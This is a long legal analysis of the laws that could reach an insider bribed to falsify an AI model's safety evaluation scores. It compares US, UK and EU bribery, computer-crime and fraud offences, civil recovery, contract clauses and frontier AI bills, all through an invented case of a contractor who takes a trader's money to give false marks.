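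### Bribery under state law

According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 641.3*, employees commit commercial bribery in California if they corruptly accept money from someone other than their employer, without the employer's knowledge or consent, in return for using their position to benefit that person. Anyone who corruptly offers or gives money on those terms is also guilty. "Corruptly" means with the specific intent to injure or defraud an employer or one of its competitors. The bribe must exceed $250, and if it exceeds $1,000 the sentence can be up to three years.

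The contractor took $50,000 from the trader, hid it, and in return produced the score that won the trader's bet. The remaining questions are whether the contractor intended to injure or defraud the employer, and who the employer was. Both issues were in dispute in *The People v. James William Riley et al* (California Court of Appeal, 2015). James Riley, an insurance broker, had given cashier's cheques to Ryan Robinson, the chief financial officer of the Pechanga casino, and charged the casino large fees, including $1,055,000 on a policy with a premium of $1,105,000. The defendants argued that no payment matched any particular insurance deal, but the judges said the statute does not require a match. They said it was commercial bribery if Robinson took the money and as a result looked the other way, intending to injure or defraud the casino.

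The defendants also pointed out that the casino had received the insurance it needed, sometimes for less than other casinos paid. They relied on an earlier ruling that found no commercial bribery where the employer might still have got what it paid for at a market price. The judges held that injury includes every kind of economic loss, including excessive fees. The contractor would have a weaker argument than Riley, because the developer paid for correct marks and got 20 false ones.

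Four of the six convictions in *Riley* failed because the indictment named the wrong employer. Robinson had left the casino in May 2006 for a job with the tribal government, a separate entity. He was still arranging the casino's insurance at the time of the July and August payments, but he no longer worked for it. Markers often work for a data company that the developer hires. A prosecutor who named the developer as the employer would have to prove that the marker was its agent, because the statute counts agents as employees. Otherwise the charge would have to name the data company.

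The reference to competitors could help prosecutors if a developer's rival bribed someone at a third-party evaluator to exaggerate the danger of the developer's model. The evaluator would be the insider's employer, but the developer would suffer most of the harm. If one of the rival's executives paid the bribe, the developer would be a competitor of the payer's employer, so intent to injure the developer would count. If a trader acting alone paid it, the trader would have no employer, so prosecutors would have to prove intent to injure or defraud the evaluator.

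The Travel Act can turn this state offence into a federal one. It punishes anyone who travels between states, or uses facilities such as the mail or telephone lines between them, to promote certain crimes and then takes a further step to carry them out. Those crimes include bribery that violates state law, and the Supreme Court held in *Perrin* that bribing private employees counts. The conspirators in that case had promised Roger Willis, an analyst at a Louisiana company that sold geological surveys, a share of the profits if he stole its data. Phone calls to Texas and a parcel sent back by bus provided the link between states. An email that crossed a state line would presumably be enough in the trader's case.

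The maximum sentence under the Travel Act is five years, longer than California's three. But the federal offence depends on state law. When Congress passed the Act in 1961, 14 states had general laws against commercial bribery and 28 had narrower ones, many of them limited to sport. More states have passed such laws since. Where a state's law covers only athletes and bank staff, bribing a marker would not violate the Travel Act.

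### Hacking and trade-secret law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login for a police database and used it to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 2021 that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to see that information for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of an employee who is allowed to open business records for billing but sells them to a competitor or a foreign government. That employee does not break this part of the law. A contractor who has permission to enter marks and enters false ones presumably does not break it either.

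The result changes if the contractor opens a part of the system that is off limits. If each of ten markers had access only to their own 20 tasks, a marker who altered a colleague's marks would probably commit this offence. The developer should separate the files with passwords or permissions, because the court left open whether a written rule alone can put part of a computer off limits.

The same act makes it a separate crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and a valid login is a much weaker defence to that charge. Michael Thomas, an IT manager, deleted his employer's backup files and sabotaged other systems before he resigned. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), he argued that his job allowed him to delete files. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because permission to delete files as part of a job does not include permission to cause harm. In August 2025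 Davis Lu, a software developer in Texas, received four years in prison for planting code in his employer's network that locked out thousands of users when the company disabled his account.

The act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Changing a correct mark in the developer's records fits this definition fairly well. But the contractor entered false marks from the start, so no accurate record became inaccurate, and a judge might find no damage. Unlike bribery, the offence requires no outside payment, so it could reach an insider who bets personally or holds a grudge. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison if the damage causes at least $5,000 in losses or certain other harms, including a threat to public health or safety.

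Trade-secret law is mainly useful against leaks. Test questions and unpublished scores can be trade secrets if they have value because they are secret and the developer takes reasonable steps to protect them. An insider who sells them can face up to ten years in prison, or 15 if prosecutors prove that the insider intended to benefit a foreign government, which they failed to do in the Ding case. Marking an answer falsely doesn't reveal or take anything, so a contractor who never told the trader about the test's contents or true score would probably be safe from this charge.

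### When a foreign state pays

The closest precedent for prosecuting an evaluator who takes money from a foreign government is the case of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In December 2014 Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman, gave him a luxury watch and discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo then repeatedly looked up the account holder's private details. Binasaker later sent him $300,000 in three payments. A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including honest-services fraud, and acquitted him on five others. In *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered that he be resentenced.

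One of his convictions was for acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the US attorney general. Prosecutors have to prove that the person acted in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. They don't have to prove that the employer lost anything or that the information was secret, so the offence could cover a marker who changed scores on a foreign official's instructions. The maximum sentence is ten years. But if the official paid through an intermediary who claimed to be a trader, the marker could plausibly deny agreeing to work for a government.

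### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 focuses on how a person does the work, whereas California's law concerns the injury to an employer. The Act makes it a crime to offer or accept a reward for improperly performing any business or work activity that people expect someone to carry out in good faith, impartially or from a position of trust. The test is what a reasonable person in the UK would expect, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the employer was unaware of the payment or that anyone meant to harm it. Both payer and recipient face up to ten years in prison. Marking a safety test is work that ought to be impartial, so if the trader and contractor had made their deal in Britain, both would probably be guilty. Accepting the money can itself be improper, so prosecutors might not have to prove that the contractor gave a false mark.

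Fraud by abuse of position, an offence under the Fraud Act 2006, also carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to people who dishonestly abuse, for gain, a position that requires them to safeguard someone's financial interests or not to act against them. A finance director clearly holds such a position, but a marker might not, and the marker would not be expected to protect the finances of an outsider harmed by the model.

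The National Security Act 2023 gives prosecutors stronger options when a foreign state pays the insider. Accepting a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service carries up to 14 years in prison if the recipient knows, or ought to know, where it came from. There are exceptions, including one for fair payment for legitimate work. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the recipient did anything in return, so they could avoid arguing about test scores. The act also makes sabotage punishable by up to life imprisonment. A person commits this offence by damaging an asset on behalf of a foreign power, for a purpose they know, or should know, is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. Damage includes altering the asset or making it less reliable. An evaluation record might qualify as an asset, but it is unlike the power stations and cables usually associated with sabotage.

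EU law sets a minimum standard for criminalising private-sector bribery and leaves the rest to national law. A 2003 framework decision requires member states to criminalise bribes that lead someone working for a private organisation to breach their duties, with a maximum sentence of at least one to three years. In December 2025 negotiators agreed on a directive to replace it, with maximum sentences of at least three to five years depending on the offence. Member states need time to write a directive into national law, so for now the crime a bribed insider commits depends on where they work.

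Differences between national bribery laws can decide whether a bribed insider has committed a crime. French law punishes private employees who take bribes to break a legal, contractual or professional duty, and this would cover a marker. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Germany's main private-sector bribery offence concerns bribes connected with the purchase of goods or services. It would clearly cover a purchasing manager who took money to choose one evaluator over another, but probably not a marker who took money to falsify a score.

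### When the employer wants the false result

Most of the US offences are written for cases in which an outsider has turned the insider against the employer. If a manager tells the contractor to mark leniently so that the launch can go ahead, no outsider has paid a bribe, and California's law does not apply because the employer knows what is happening. In *Skilling*, prosecutors accused Jeffrey Skilling of deceiving investors to support Enron's share price. The Supreme Court found that he had not committed honest-services fraud, because nobody had paid him a bribe to deceive them.

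Payments to outside evaluators can raise the same problem. If a developer secretly pays an evaluator's analyst for a lenient report, the analyst has betrayed their employer, and this is ordinary commercial bribery. If the evaluator's leaders know about the payment and approve it, nobody has betrayed the evaluator, so the offense may not apply. The people who relied on the report lose the most, but they employ neither party to the deal. The Bribery Act leaves a smaller gap in Britain, because a prosecutor could argue that a reasonable person expects an evaluator to be impartial whatever its leaders have agreed to.

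If the insider is a public official, the betrayed party can be the public. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Ridley-Thomas* (2026) upheld a former Los Angeles county supervisor's convictions for honest-services fraud and for bribery involving a programme that received federal funds. A separate bribery law covers federal officials and carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. The same false mark would therefore be a crime against the public at a government testing institute, but mainly a crime against the company at a private one. The law on federally funded programmes narrows this difference slightly because it also covers staff of private organisations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance, which might include a university laboratory that tests models.

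Laws against lying to the government are the best objection to the claim that US criminal law protects only the employer. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence does not require a bribe, and the employer's consent is no defence. If a developer sent the false 20% score to a federal agency that was reviewing the model, a manager who had ordered the lenient marking could be guilty. So could the contractor, even if an honest colleague passed the score on, because federal law also punishes people who wilfully cause someone else to commit the prohibited act.

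A harsher law, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, covers anyone who falsifies a record to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. Abouammo also faced this charge. When FBI agents visited his home in Seattle and asked for proof that the Saudi money was for consulting, he created a false invoice and emailed it to them. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) that the crime is complete as soon as someone falsifies the document with the necessary intent, even if they then leave it in a drawer. But the court reversed his conviction on this count because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco, where the agents were based, instead of Seattle, where he made the invoice. If a marker in Ohio falsified a record to mislead an agency in Maryland, the trial on this charge would have to take place in Ohio.

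These offences do not require harm to the employer, so they close part of the gap. They would not apply in the hypothetical case, because the developer used its own rules and reported to no agency. A report to a state regulator would not normally be a federal matter either. Even if the contractor knew that a federal agency would receive the score, the harsher law requires intent to influence the agency's work, whereas this contractor wanted $50,000 and the trader wanted to win a bet.

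| Offence | Key element | Maximum penalty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-services wire fraud (US) | Bribe in breach of a duty of loyalty | 20 years | A contractor may owe no such duty; betting for oneself is not covered |
| Commercial bribery (California) | Secret payment and intent to injure or defraud an employer or its competitor | 3 years | Fails if the employer consents or the charge names the wrong one |
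| Travel Act (US) | Use of interstate facilities to promote state-law bribery | 5 years | Depends on the state's bribery law |
| Computer damage (US) | Intentional, unauthorised harm to data or systems | 10 years | A mark that was false from the start may not be damage |
| Trade-secret theft (US) | Taking or passing on a valuable secret | 10 years | Tampering need not reveal a secret |
| Unregistered foreign agent (US) | Acting under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years | The insider may not know who is paying |
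| False statement (US) | Material lie in a federal matter | 5 years | No federal matter, no offence |
| Falsified record (US) | Intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years | The insider may care only about the money |
| Bribery Act (UK) | Reward for improper performance | 10 years | Needs a link to the UK |
| Fraud by abuse of position (UK) | Abuse of a duty to protect someone's finances | 10 years | A marker may have no such duty |
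| Benefit from a foreign intelligence service (UK) | Insider knew or ought to have known the source | 14 years | An intermediary can hide the source |
| Private-sector bribery (EU) | Bribe for a breach of duty | Varies by country | Some national laws cover mainly purchasing |

Judges seldom impose sentences near the maximum. Kail received 30 months, Abouammo 42 months before the appeals court sent his sentence back, and Ding a day less than a year for stealing Google's secrets. In Kail's case, the judge calculated that Netflix had lost $1,505,000 on products it did not need or never fully used. A developer that caught a false score early might have lost only the cost of repeating a test, and a sentence based on that loss would reflect little of the danger to everyone else.

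### Proving the bribe and the lie

A suspicious score is poor evidence of a crime. Luck would produce a gap like the one between the contractor's score and a typical honest re-run only about one time in 50. But if one marker in 1,000 takes bribes, about 20 innocent markers would show such a gap for every guilty one, so the gap doesn't make the contractor 98% likely to be guilty.

The crime of bribery is the corrupt agreement, so the pair could be guilty even if the FBI had arrested them before the contractor marked a single answer. The false marks would help show what the money was for, but prosecutors would not have to rule out luck as the explanation for the score. A prosecutor with good evidence of the payment should therefore prefer a bribery charge to one of computer damage or falsifying records, which would require proof that the contractor had damaged or falsified something.

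The main dispute at trial would then be over the reason for the payment. Kail said he had been paid for lawful advice to the suppliers. Riley described his payments to Robinson as loans or gifts to a friend, plus an investment in an unrelated business. Abouammo told the FBI that the Saudi money was for consulting work after he had left Twitter. An evaluator who consults on the side could easily give a similar explanation, and the payer would have good reason to confirm it.

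Prosecutors defeated these explanations with records made at the time. Every supplier who testified in Kail's case denied agreeing to exchange payments for contracts, but the Ninth Circuit found that the documents showed otherwise. Riley gave Robinson $50,000 three weeks after a revised agreement raised Riley's fee by $820,000. Data in Abouammo's invoice file showed that he created it while the agents were waiting downstairs. He also told them that the watch was worth about $500, although he had tried to sell it for $42,000. Judges allow juries to infer intent to defraud from this kind of concealment.

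Even so, the evidence may not convince every jury. Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages in which Abouammo allegedly passed on private details, and the trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that he had. The first jury in Riley's case could not agree on any count. California prosecutors have a slightly easier task than federal ones because the California Court of Appeal has held that they don't have to match each payment with a particular favour. That would help if a trader paid an evaluator a monthly retainer and asked for a lower score only once.

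How hard it would be to prove intent to defraud depends on which stage of the test the insider worked on. A marker would have trouble explaining 20 errors in the same direction, but an analyst who was paid to exclude refusals from a score could point out that respectable evaluators do the same. The Congressional Research Service explains that someone who gives an honest opinion has no intent to defraud, even if the opinion is wrong. Against an analyst, the prosecution would have to rely almost entirely on the payment and any messages about it.

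The best witness is usually an insider who has changed sides. Willis, the analyst in *Perrin*, went to the FBI after a meeting with the conspirators and let agents record his conversations with them. The jury heard many of the 47 tapes and convicted Vincent Perrin, the consulting geologist who was to interpret the stolen data. If the contractor in the invented case had reported the trader's first message, prosecutors might have had a strong case against the trader even if the contractor had never entered a false mark.

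## What can employers recover, and what can contracts add?

A developer that discovers the bribe can dismiss the contractor and sue both the contractor and the trader without waiting for a prosecutor. In a civil court, it usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. Its main claim rests on the duty of loyalty, which forbids people trusted to act for someone else from taking secret profits or getting into a conflict of interest. US employees generally owe this duty, and so do some contractors.

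In the invented case, suppose the developer hired the contractor directly for $10,000 and the trader made $250,000 on the bet after paying the $50,000 bribe. The developer later discovered the false score and withdrew the model while it added safeguards. This cost $8 million, but the early release had earned $3 million, so the developer's net loss was $5 million.

### The bribe belongs to the employer

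In *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014), the UK Supreme Court decided that an agent holds a bribe on trust for the person the agent works for, who therefore owns it. A group of investors had used Cedar, a consultancy, to negotiate the €211.5 million purchase of a hotel business in Monte Carlo. Cedar had also arranged for the seller to pay it €10 million, which it did not properly disclose to the investors. By the time of the final appeal, Cedar accepted that it had to pay them that sum, and the dispute was about whether they also owned the money it had received.

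Owning the bribe, rather than being owed its value, matters most when the bribed person can't pay all their debts. Suppose the contractor spent the bribe on a car that is still worth $50,000, has no other assets and owes other people $150,000. If the developer were merely owed $50,000, it would share the car's value with the other creditors and get $12,500. As the owner, it gets the full $50,000. It can also claim whatever the contractor bought with the bribe, and recover the money from anyone who accepted it knowing where it came from. The judges accepted that other creditors lose out, but thought the money should never have been among the agent's assets. They also quoted an Australian judgment that listed US jurisdictions among those with a similar rule, though each US state decides this for itself.

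A developer suing over a bribe does not have to prove that it influenced the person who took it. An English judge explained in 1899 that a bribe's effect would be "almost impossible to ascertain". A civil claim against an analyst who took money and then left refusals out of a score is much easier than a prosecution, because the secret payment is itself the wrong.

But the recipient must have owed a duty of loyalty. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), car buyers sued lenders that had paid commission to car dealers without fully disclosing it. The bribery claims failed because the dealers were openly pursuing their own profit and so owed the buyers no such duty. A contract that merely requires someone to give disinterested advice does not create that duty. Neither does the power to influence a decision, since a wine waiter can influence a customer's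 choice without owing the customer loyalty.

Some older cases that the UK Supreme Court reviewed resemble a falsified evaluation. An engineer certified that a contractor had laid cables properly, and secretly accepted a profitable subcontract from the same contractor. A vet took money from the seller of two horses he was to certify as sound, and a police officer took bribes to file false reports on premises he was watching. All three owed a duty of loyalty, and the engineer would have owed it even as an independent contractor. An analyst whose summary decides whether a model is released is in much the same position as the engineer. A crowd worker's position is less clear, but the judges approved an old remark that even an errand boy owes such a duty over the change he brings back, so the worker might owe a duty limited to the marks they give.

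### Forfeited pay

In New York, employers can recover more than the bribe. Under the state's faithless-servant doctrine, a disloyal employee can lose all the pay earned during the period of disloyalty. John Whalen, the parks director of Binghamton, stole more than $50,000 from the city over nearly six years. In *City of Binghamton v Whalen* (2016), the New York Appellate Division ordered him to return $316,535.54, his entire pay for that period, although the trial judge had thought that 35 otherwise unblemished years might count in his favour. The city did not have to show that his work had been poor. An evaluator earning $400,000 a year who took the $50,000 bribe and was caught nine months later could forfeit $300,000 in pay.

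The doctrine applies less clearly to a single bribe. New York courts use two standards, and under the stricter one the disloyalty must affect the most important part of the job. Judges have sometimes excused a single disloyal act, so an evaluator who falsified one test might avoid forfeiture. In the Southern District of New York's *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron*, a portfolio manager admitted to only one instance of insider trading but had concealed it for years. The judge ordered him to forfeit $31,067,356.76, minus what he already owed the bank as restitution. She gave weight to the bank's code of conduct, which required him to report his own violations promptly. Under a similar clause at an AI developer, an evaluator who falsified a test would remain in breach until they reported it.

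People paid by the task may lose much less. If the developer agreed to pay $50 for marking each of the 200 answers, the contractor could argue for keeping the $9,000 earned on the 180 honest marks and returning only $1,000. The developer would reply that the 20 false marks spoiled the single score that all 200 were meant to produce. The developer probably has the better argument, because a worker can keep the pay only for tasks that the disloyalty did not taint.

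None of this helps a developer whose staff are covered by other states' laws. Skowron lived in Connecticut and said he did most of his work there, but his contract chose New York law and the judge applied it. A California developer could not easily do the same, because employees who mainly live and work in California can generally reject a clause that deprives them of the protection of the state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

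### Claims against the payer

In England, a bribed agent's employer can also sue the payer for either the amount of the bribe or the employer's actual loss, but not both. The rule grew out of cases about suppliers who paid bribes, in which judges presume that the supplier added the bribe to the price. This claim might fail in the invented case, because the UK Supreme Court describes a bribe as a payment to the agent of the other party to a transaction, and the trader sold nothing to the developer. If it failed, the developer would have to prove that the trader dishonestly helped the contractor to break a duty of loyalty. The claim's history is also in dispute. Goukamp (2026), in *The tort of bribery*, points out that none of the great 20th-century works on English civil wrongs mentions bribery as a separate wrong.

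Employers can recover more from the trader in California. In the California Court of Appeal's *Co. of San Bernardino v. Walsh* (2007), former county administrator Harry Mays and waste-company executive Kenneth Walsh had paid Mays' successor, James Hlawek, more than $90,000 to help the company win a contract. The trial judge held all three liable for $4,242,626. The award covered the bribes, kickbacks from a trucking firm, most of Mays' consulting fees and Hlawek's salary, which the Los Angeles Times (2004) put at $774,000.

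Mays and Walsh argued that the contract was a good bargain and that the county's money had not paid for the bribes. The appeal judges found that the county had lost millions, but they upheld the award on the ground that someone who actively helps an official break a duty of loyalty must surrender the gains even if the victim lost nothing. Otherwise, bribery would be more profitable than honest work. On that reasoning, the developer could claim the trader's $250,000 profit.

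The trader would argue that the winnings came from other gamblers, while the county's payments to the waste company had funded Mays' fees. The judges also emphasized the harm to public government. The claim to the winnings is therefore plausible but much less secure than the claim to the bribe.

A civil claim can succeed even where a prosecution has failed. William McCook was acquitted of bribing Hlawek over a billboard lease, but the same appeal judges upheld the county's civil judgment against him. More often, the criminal case establishes much of what the civil claim needs. Whalen, Skowron, Mays and Walsh had all pleaded guilty before they lost in the civil courts. Suing is also slow. The county filed its claim in June 2000, and the appeal ended in December 2007.

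### The loss that remains

If every claim succeeds, the developer recovers $50,000 from the bribe, up to $10,000 in fees and $250,000 in winnings. That is at most $310,000, or about 6% of its $5 million loss. To recover the rest, it would have to prove what would have happened if the contractor had reported the true score. The defendants would argue that a shorter withdrawal would have been enough, that the early release earned more than $3 million, or that customers would have left anyway.

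Skowron's case followed the same pattern. Morgan Stanley sued him for his pay and for $33 million that the sentencing judge had refused to award it, according to Financial Advisor. It won the claim for his pay without a trial, but the court had already dismissed one of its other claims and part of another.

A large judgment is also worth little if the defendant has few assets, so the developer might never collect most of a $5 million award against the contractor. Judges in California can add punitive damages, but the developer would have to prove what the defendant could afford, because these awards are meant to deter defendants, not ruin them. Mays and Walsh hid their wealth and lied about it at trial. The bribe can also be much smaller than the damage. At Coinbase, the alleged bribes came to less than 0.2% of the company's reimbursements and legal costs for 2025.

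The developer cannot sue for harm the model does to strangers, except to recover what it has had to pay them. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the $5 million would not include the hospital's losses.

### When the marker works for a vendor

The developer's position is weaker if a data company supplies the marker. The marker's contract and main duty of loyalty are then with the data company, which can dismiss the marker and claim the bribe. The developer can do neither directly, even though it suffered most of the loss. It could still sue the marker for fraud, since the marker knew that the developer would rely on the false score, and it could sue the trader for deliberately causing the data company to break its contract with the developer.

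The data company is usually the one to sue, because it has a contract with the developer and more money than a marker. The claim's success depends on what the company promised. If it promised only to supply trained markers, it may not have breached its contract, even if a marker was dishonest. A developer could instead ask each marker to sign a short agreement with it directly, promising honest marks and disclosure of outside payments. This would remove much of the legal difference between an employee and a vendor's worker, though a court might take it as a sign that the developer employs the markers too.

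### Who compensates strangers

A stranger harmed by the model could sue the contractor, but would do better to sue a company that can pay. In the United States, employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. A marker who takes a trader's money to deceive the employer is acting for someone else, so many courts would find that this conduct fell outside that scope. English law is similar. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. California courts are somewhat more willing to hold employers liable, since they ask whether the business itself created the risk of the wrong.

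Companies can also be liable for their own carelessness. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US developers already owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. In one hypothetical example, a company releases a model without carefully testing how criminals could misuse it, and someone uses it to build a computer worm. The paper considers it plausible that the company would be liable.

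The deceived developer has a better defence, because it tested the model and the score was below its limit. The victim would have to argue that the developer was careless to let one unsupervised contractor decide that score. Courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most developers had a second person re-mark a sample of answers, a developer that didn't would struggle to defend itself, and the bribery would support the victim's case rather than excuse the developer.

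The victim would face other obstacles. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that AI was involved, and that courts can reject a claim if the misuse was unforeseeable. In the invented case, the victim would also have to show that the missing safeguards would have stopped the attack. Even a successful claim would recover no more than the company could pay, which would not cover a catastrophe.

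A data company is less likely than the developer to owe the victim a duty, because it neither built nor released the model. But outsourcing firms do face claims from victims, as TaskUs does from Coinbase's customers. An agreement between the developer and the data company to limit what they owe each other does not bind the victim.

### Clauses that could help

Contracts can't give a contractor the money to pay damages, but they can make a breach easier to prove and let the developer withhold money it has not yet paid. Some of the clauses in the table are in use, though mostly at banks. Others are proposals, and the last four are illustrations based on ordinary supply contracts. Developers seldom publish their contracts, so some may already use clauses listed here as proposals.

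| Clause | Who uses or suggests it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| No trading on inside information | In use at Morgan Stanley when it employed Skowron | Relatives' accounts are hard to see |
| Duty to report one's own violations | In use at Morgan Stanley at that time | The guilty may stay silent |
| Loss of unvested shares on dismissal for cause | In use at Citigroup | Markers rarely have shares |
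| Conflict-of-interest checks on outside assessors | In use at OpenAI for Transluce's staff | The developer helps to decide who examines it |
| Declaration of financial ties abroad | Suggested by Just Security as part of vetting | Misses domestic bribes |
| Confidential channel for reporting approaches | Suggested by Delaney and colleagues | Must not replace reports to the authorities |
| Cooling-off period before joining a competitor | Suggested by Charnock and colleagues | Largely unenforceable against workers in California |
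| Vendor's warranty that results are complete and honest | Illustration | Worth only what the vendor can pay |
| Right to audit the vendor's marks and records | Illustration | Does not reach workers' bank accounts |
| Agreed damages for a false result | Illustration | Void in California if unreasonable when agreed |
| Part of the fee held back until a re-mark | Illustration | Small vendors may struggle to wait |

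Forfeiting shares is probably the strongest of these for senior staff. Citigroup let employees take part of their pay as discounted shares, but they lost both the shares and the money they had put in if they resigned or were dismissed for cause within two years. In the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), a former stockbroker argued that this broke the state's rule that departing employees must be paid all the wages they have earned. The court disagreed because, under the plan's terms, he had not yet earned the shares. An employee with $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million if dismissed after one year. The developer would cancel the unvested shares, without having to find the employee's assets.

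It is much harder to make people give money back. For contracts dated 1 January 2026 or later, California bans most terms that require workers to repay their employer or pay an exit fee when they leave (Mayer Brown, 2026). Employers that use such terms can face civil claims. The state amended the ban in September 2026 through an urgent bill concerning contract dates (LegiScan, *CA AB1697*, 2026). A clause that made a dismissed evaluator return a bonus could fall under the ban, so it would be safer to pay the bonus only after someone has checked the evaluator's work. A California employer also cannot keep the final pay cheque to recover a bribe. It would have to pay the wages due and sue for the bribe.

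A cooling-off period would rarely bind an individual assessor in California, which voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The developer could instead get the assessor's organisation to agree not to assign that person to a competitor for a year, but the assessor could still resign and go to work for the competitor.

In vendor contracts, the most useful clause would be a warranty that every mark follows the guide and that the report includes every run. The 20 false marks would breach it whether the marker was bribed, careless or tired. To prove the breach, the developer would need only a second marker's results, not the trader's bank records. A right to audit would let the developer obtain the answers and the names of the people who marked them.

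The developer and vendor could also agree in advance on the damages for a breach. Suppose the vendor charges $10,000 for the test, and re-marking it and the vendor's other recent work would cost about $100,000. Agreed damages of $100,000 would be easy to defend as an estimate of the loss. A sum of $5 million would be closer to the developer's real loss, but a court might see it as a penalty on such a small job, and few small vendors would sign it. Larger vendors often try to cap their liability at the fees they receive, which here would limit the developer to $10,000. A developer could insist that the cap exclude fraud by the vendor's staff and require the vendor to insure against such fraud.

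## Do AI laws and bills reach the individual insider?

Contracts bind only the people who sign them, but legislators have begun to impose duties directly on frontier developers. Almost all of these duties, enacted or proposed, fall on companies and on the organisations that check their work. As far as is known, none of the measures below makes it a crime for an individual to falsify a safety evaluation. Some of the federal bills would make it easier to prosecute a bribed marker, because a federal agency would receive the test results.

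| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Closest rule to a falsified test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
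| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines on model providers possible since August 2026 | Fines for giving the European Commission misleading information |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Audits by licensed private organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In a House committee | Ban on knowing misstatements by developers and licensed auditors |
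| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Summary published | Review by licensed auditors |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside developers |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Approval required before release |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided most of it into 11 smaller bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband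 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

Developers will probably have to choose auditors before any of this is settled. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline follows September's voluntary accord, which raised the possibility of future regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). No federal law yet specifies which payments or business ties would disqualify an auditor.

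### Six questions for three texts

Three of the measures are detailed enough to compare clause by clause. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most specific about auditors. It would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess the largest developers.

| Question | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, July text |
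|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duties? | Developers | Companies that provide models; the Code binds only signatories | Developers and IVOs |
| Are false results forbidden? | Yes, if materially false, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Yes, in information supplied to the Commission | Yes, if the developer or IVO knows they are false |
| Must test records be kept? | Only the unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | Descriptions of evaluations and results, for ten years under the Code | IVO reports and supporting materials, for at least five years |
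| Are insider controls required? | For unreleased model weights | A general duty under the Code to protect against insider threats | Only protection of non-public model weights |
| Are gifts and conflicts barred for auditors? | No audit required | The Code calls for independent outside evaluators | Some conflicts barred, others left to regulation; no ban on gifts |
| Who pays the penalty? | Developer, up to $1 million per violation | Company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developer, up to $1 million per violation per day; an IVO can lose its licence |

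The three differ most over a company that unknowingly publishes a false score. In the invented case, the developer believed the contractor's false score of 20%. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would not have broken the ban on false statements, which covers only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate. The contractor knew the score was false, and US courts often treat a worker's knowledge as the employer's, but they usually make an exception for a worker who is secretly acting against the employer.

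California's ban can apply even if the developer did not know its statement was false. The developer would have to show that it made the statement in good faith, which is easy, and that the statement was reasonable. The state attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to let one contractor mark all 200 answers without anyone checking a sample. The European Commission can fine a company for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so the same carelessness could be enough for a fine in the EU.

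A deceived developer might also break its own safety framework. California's law and the July bill require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and neither makes an explicit exception for a company that an employee misled. The developer in the invented case could argue that it followed its framework, because the reported score was below the 25% limit. That argument would be weaker if the framework referred to the model's capabilities instead of its score.

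The three measures work better when the company itself wants the false result. General bribery law would not cover a manager who ordered lenient marking, but the company would be publishing a score it knew to be false, which all three measures are well suited to punish.

Test records get less protection than reports about them. The July bill would require an IVO and the developer to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials. The transcripts of a test that the IVO never examined would probably not count, so the developer could delete them, and nobody could then re-mark the contractor's answers. The bill also doesn't list failure to keep these materials among the breaches for which it would fine a developer, although the attorney general could apparently ask a court to order compliance.

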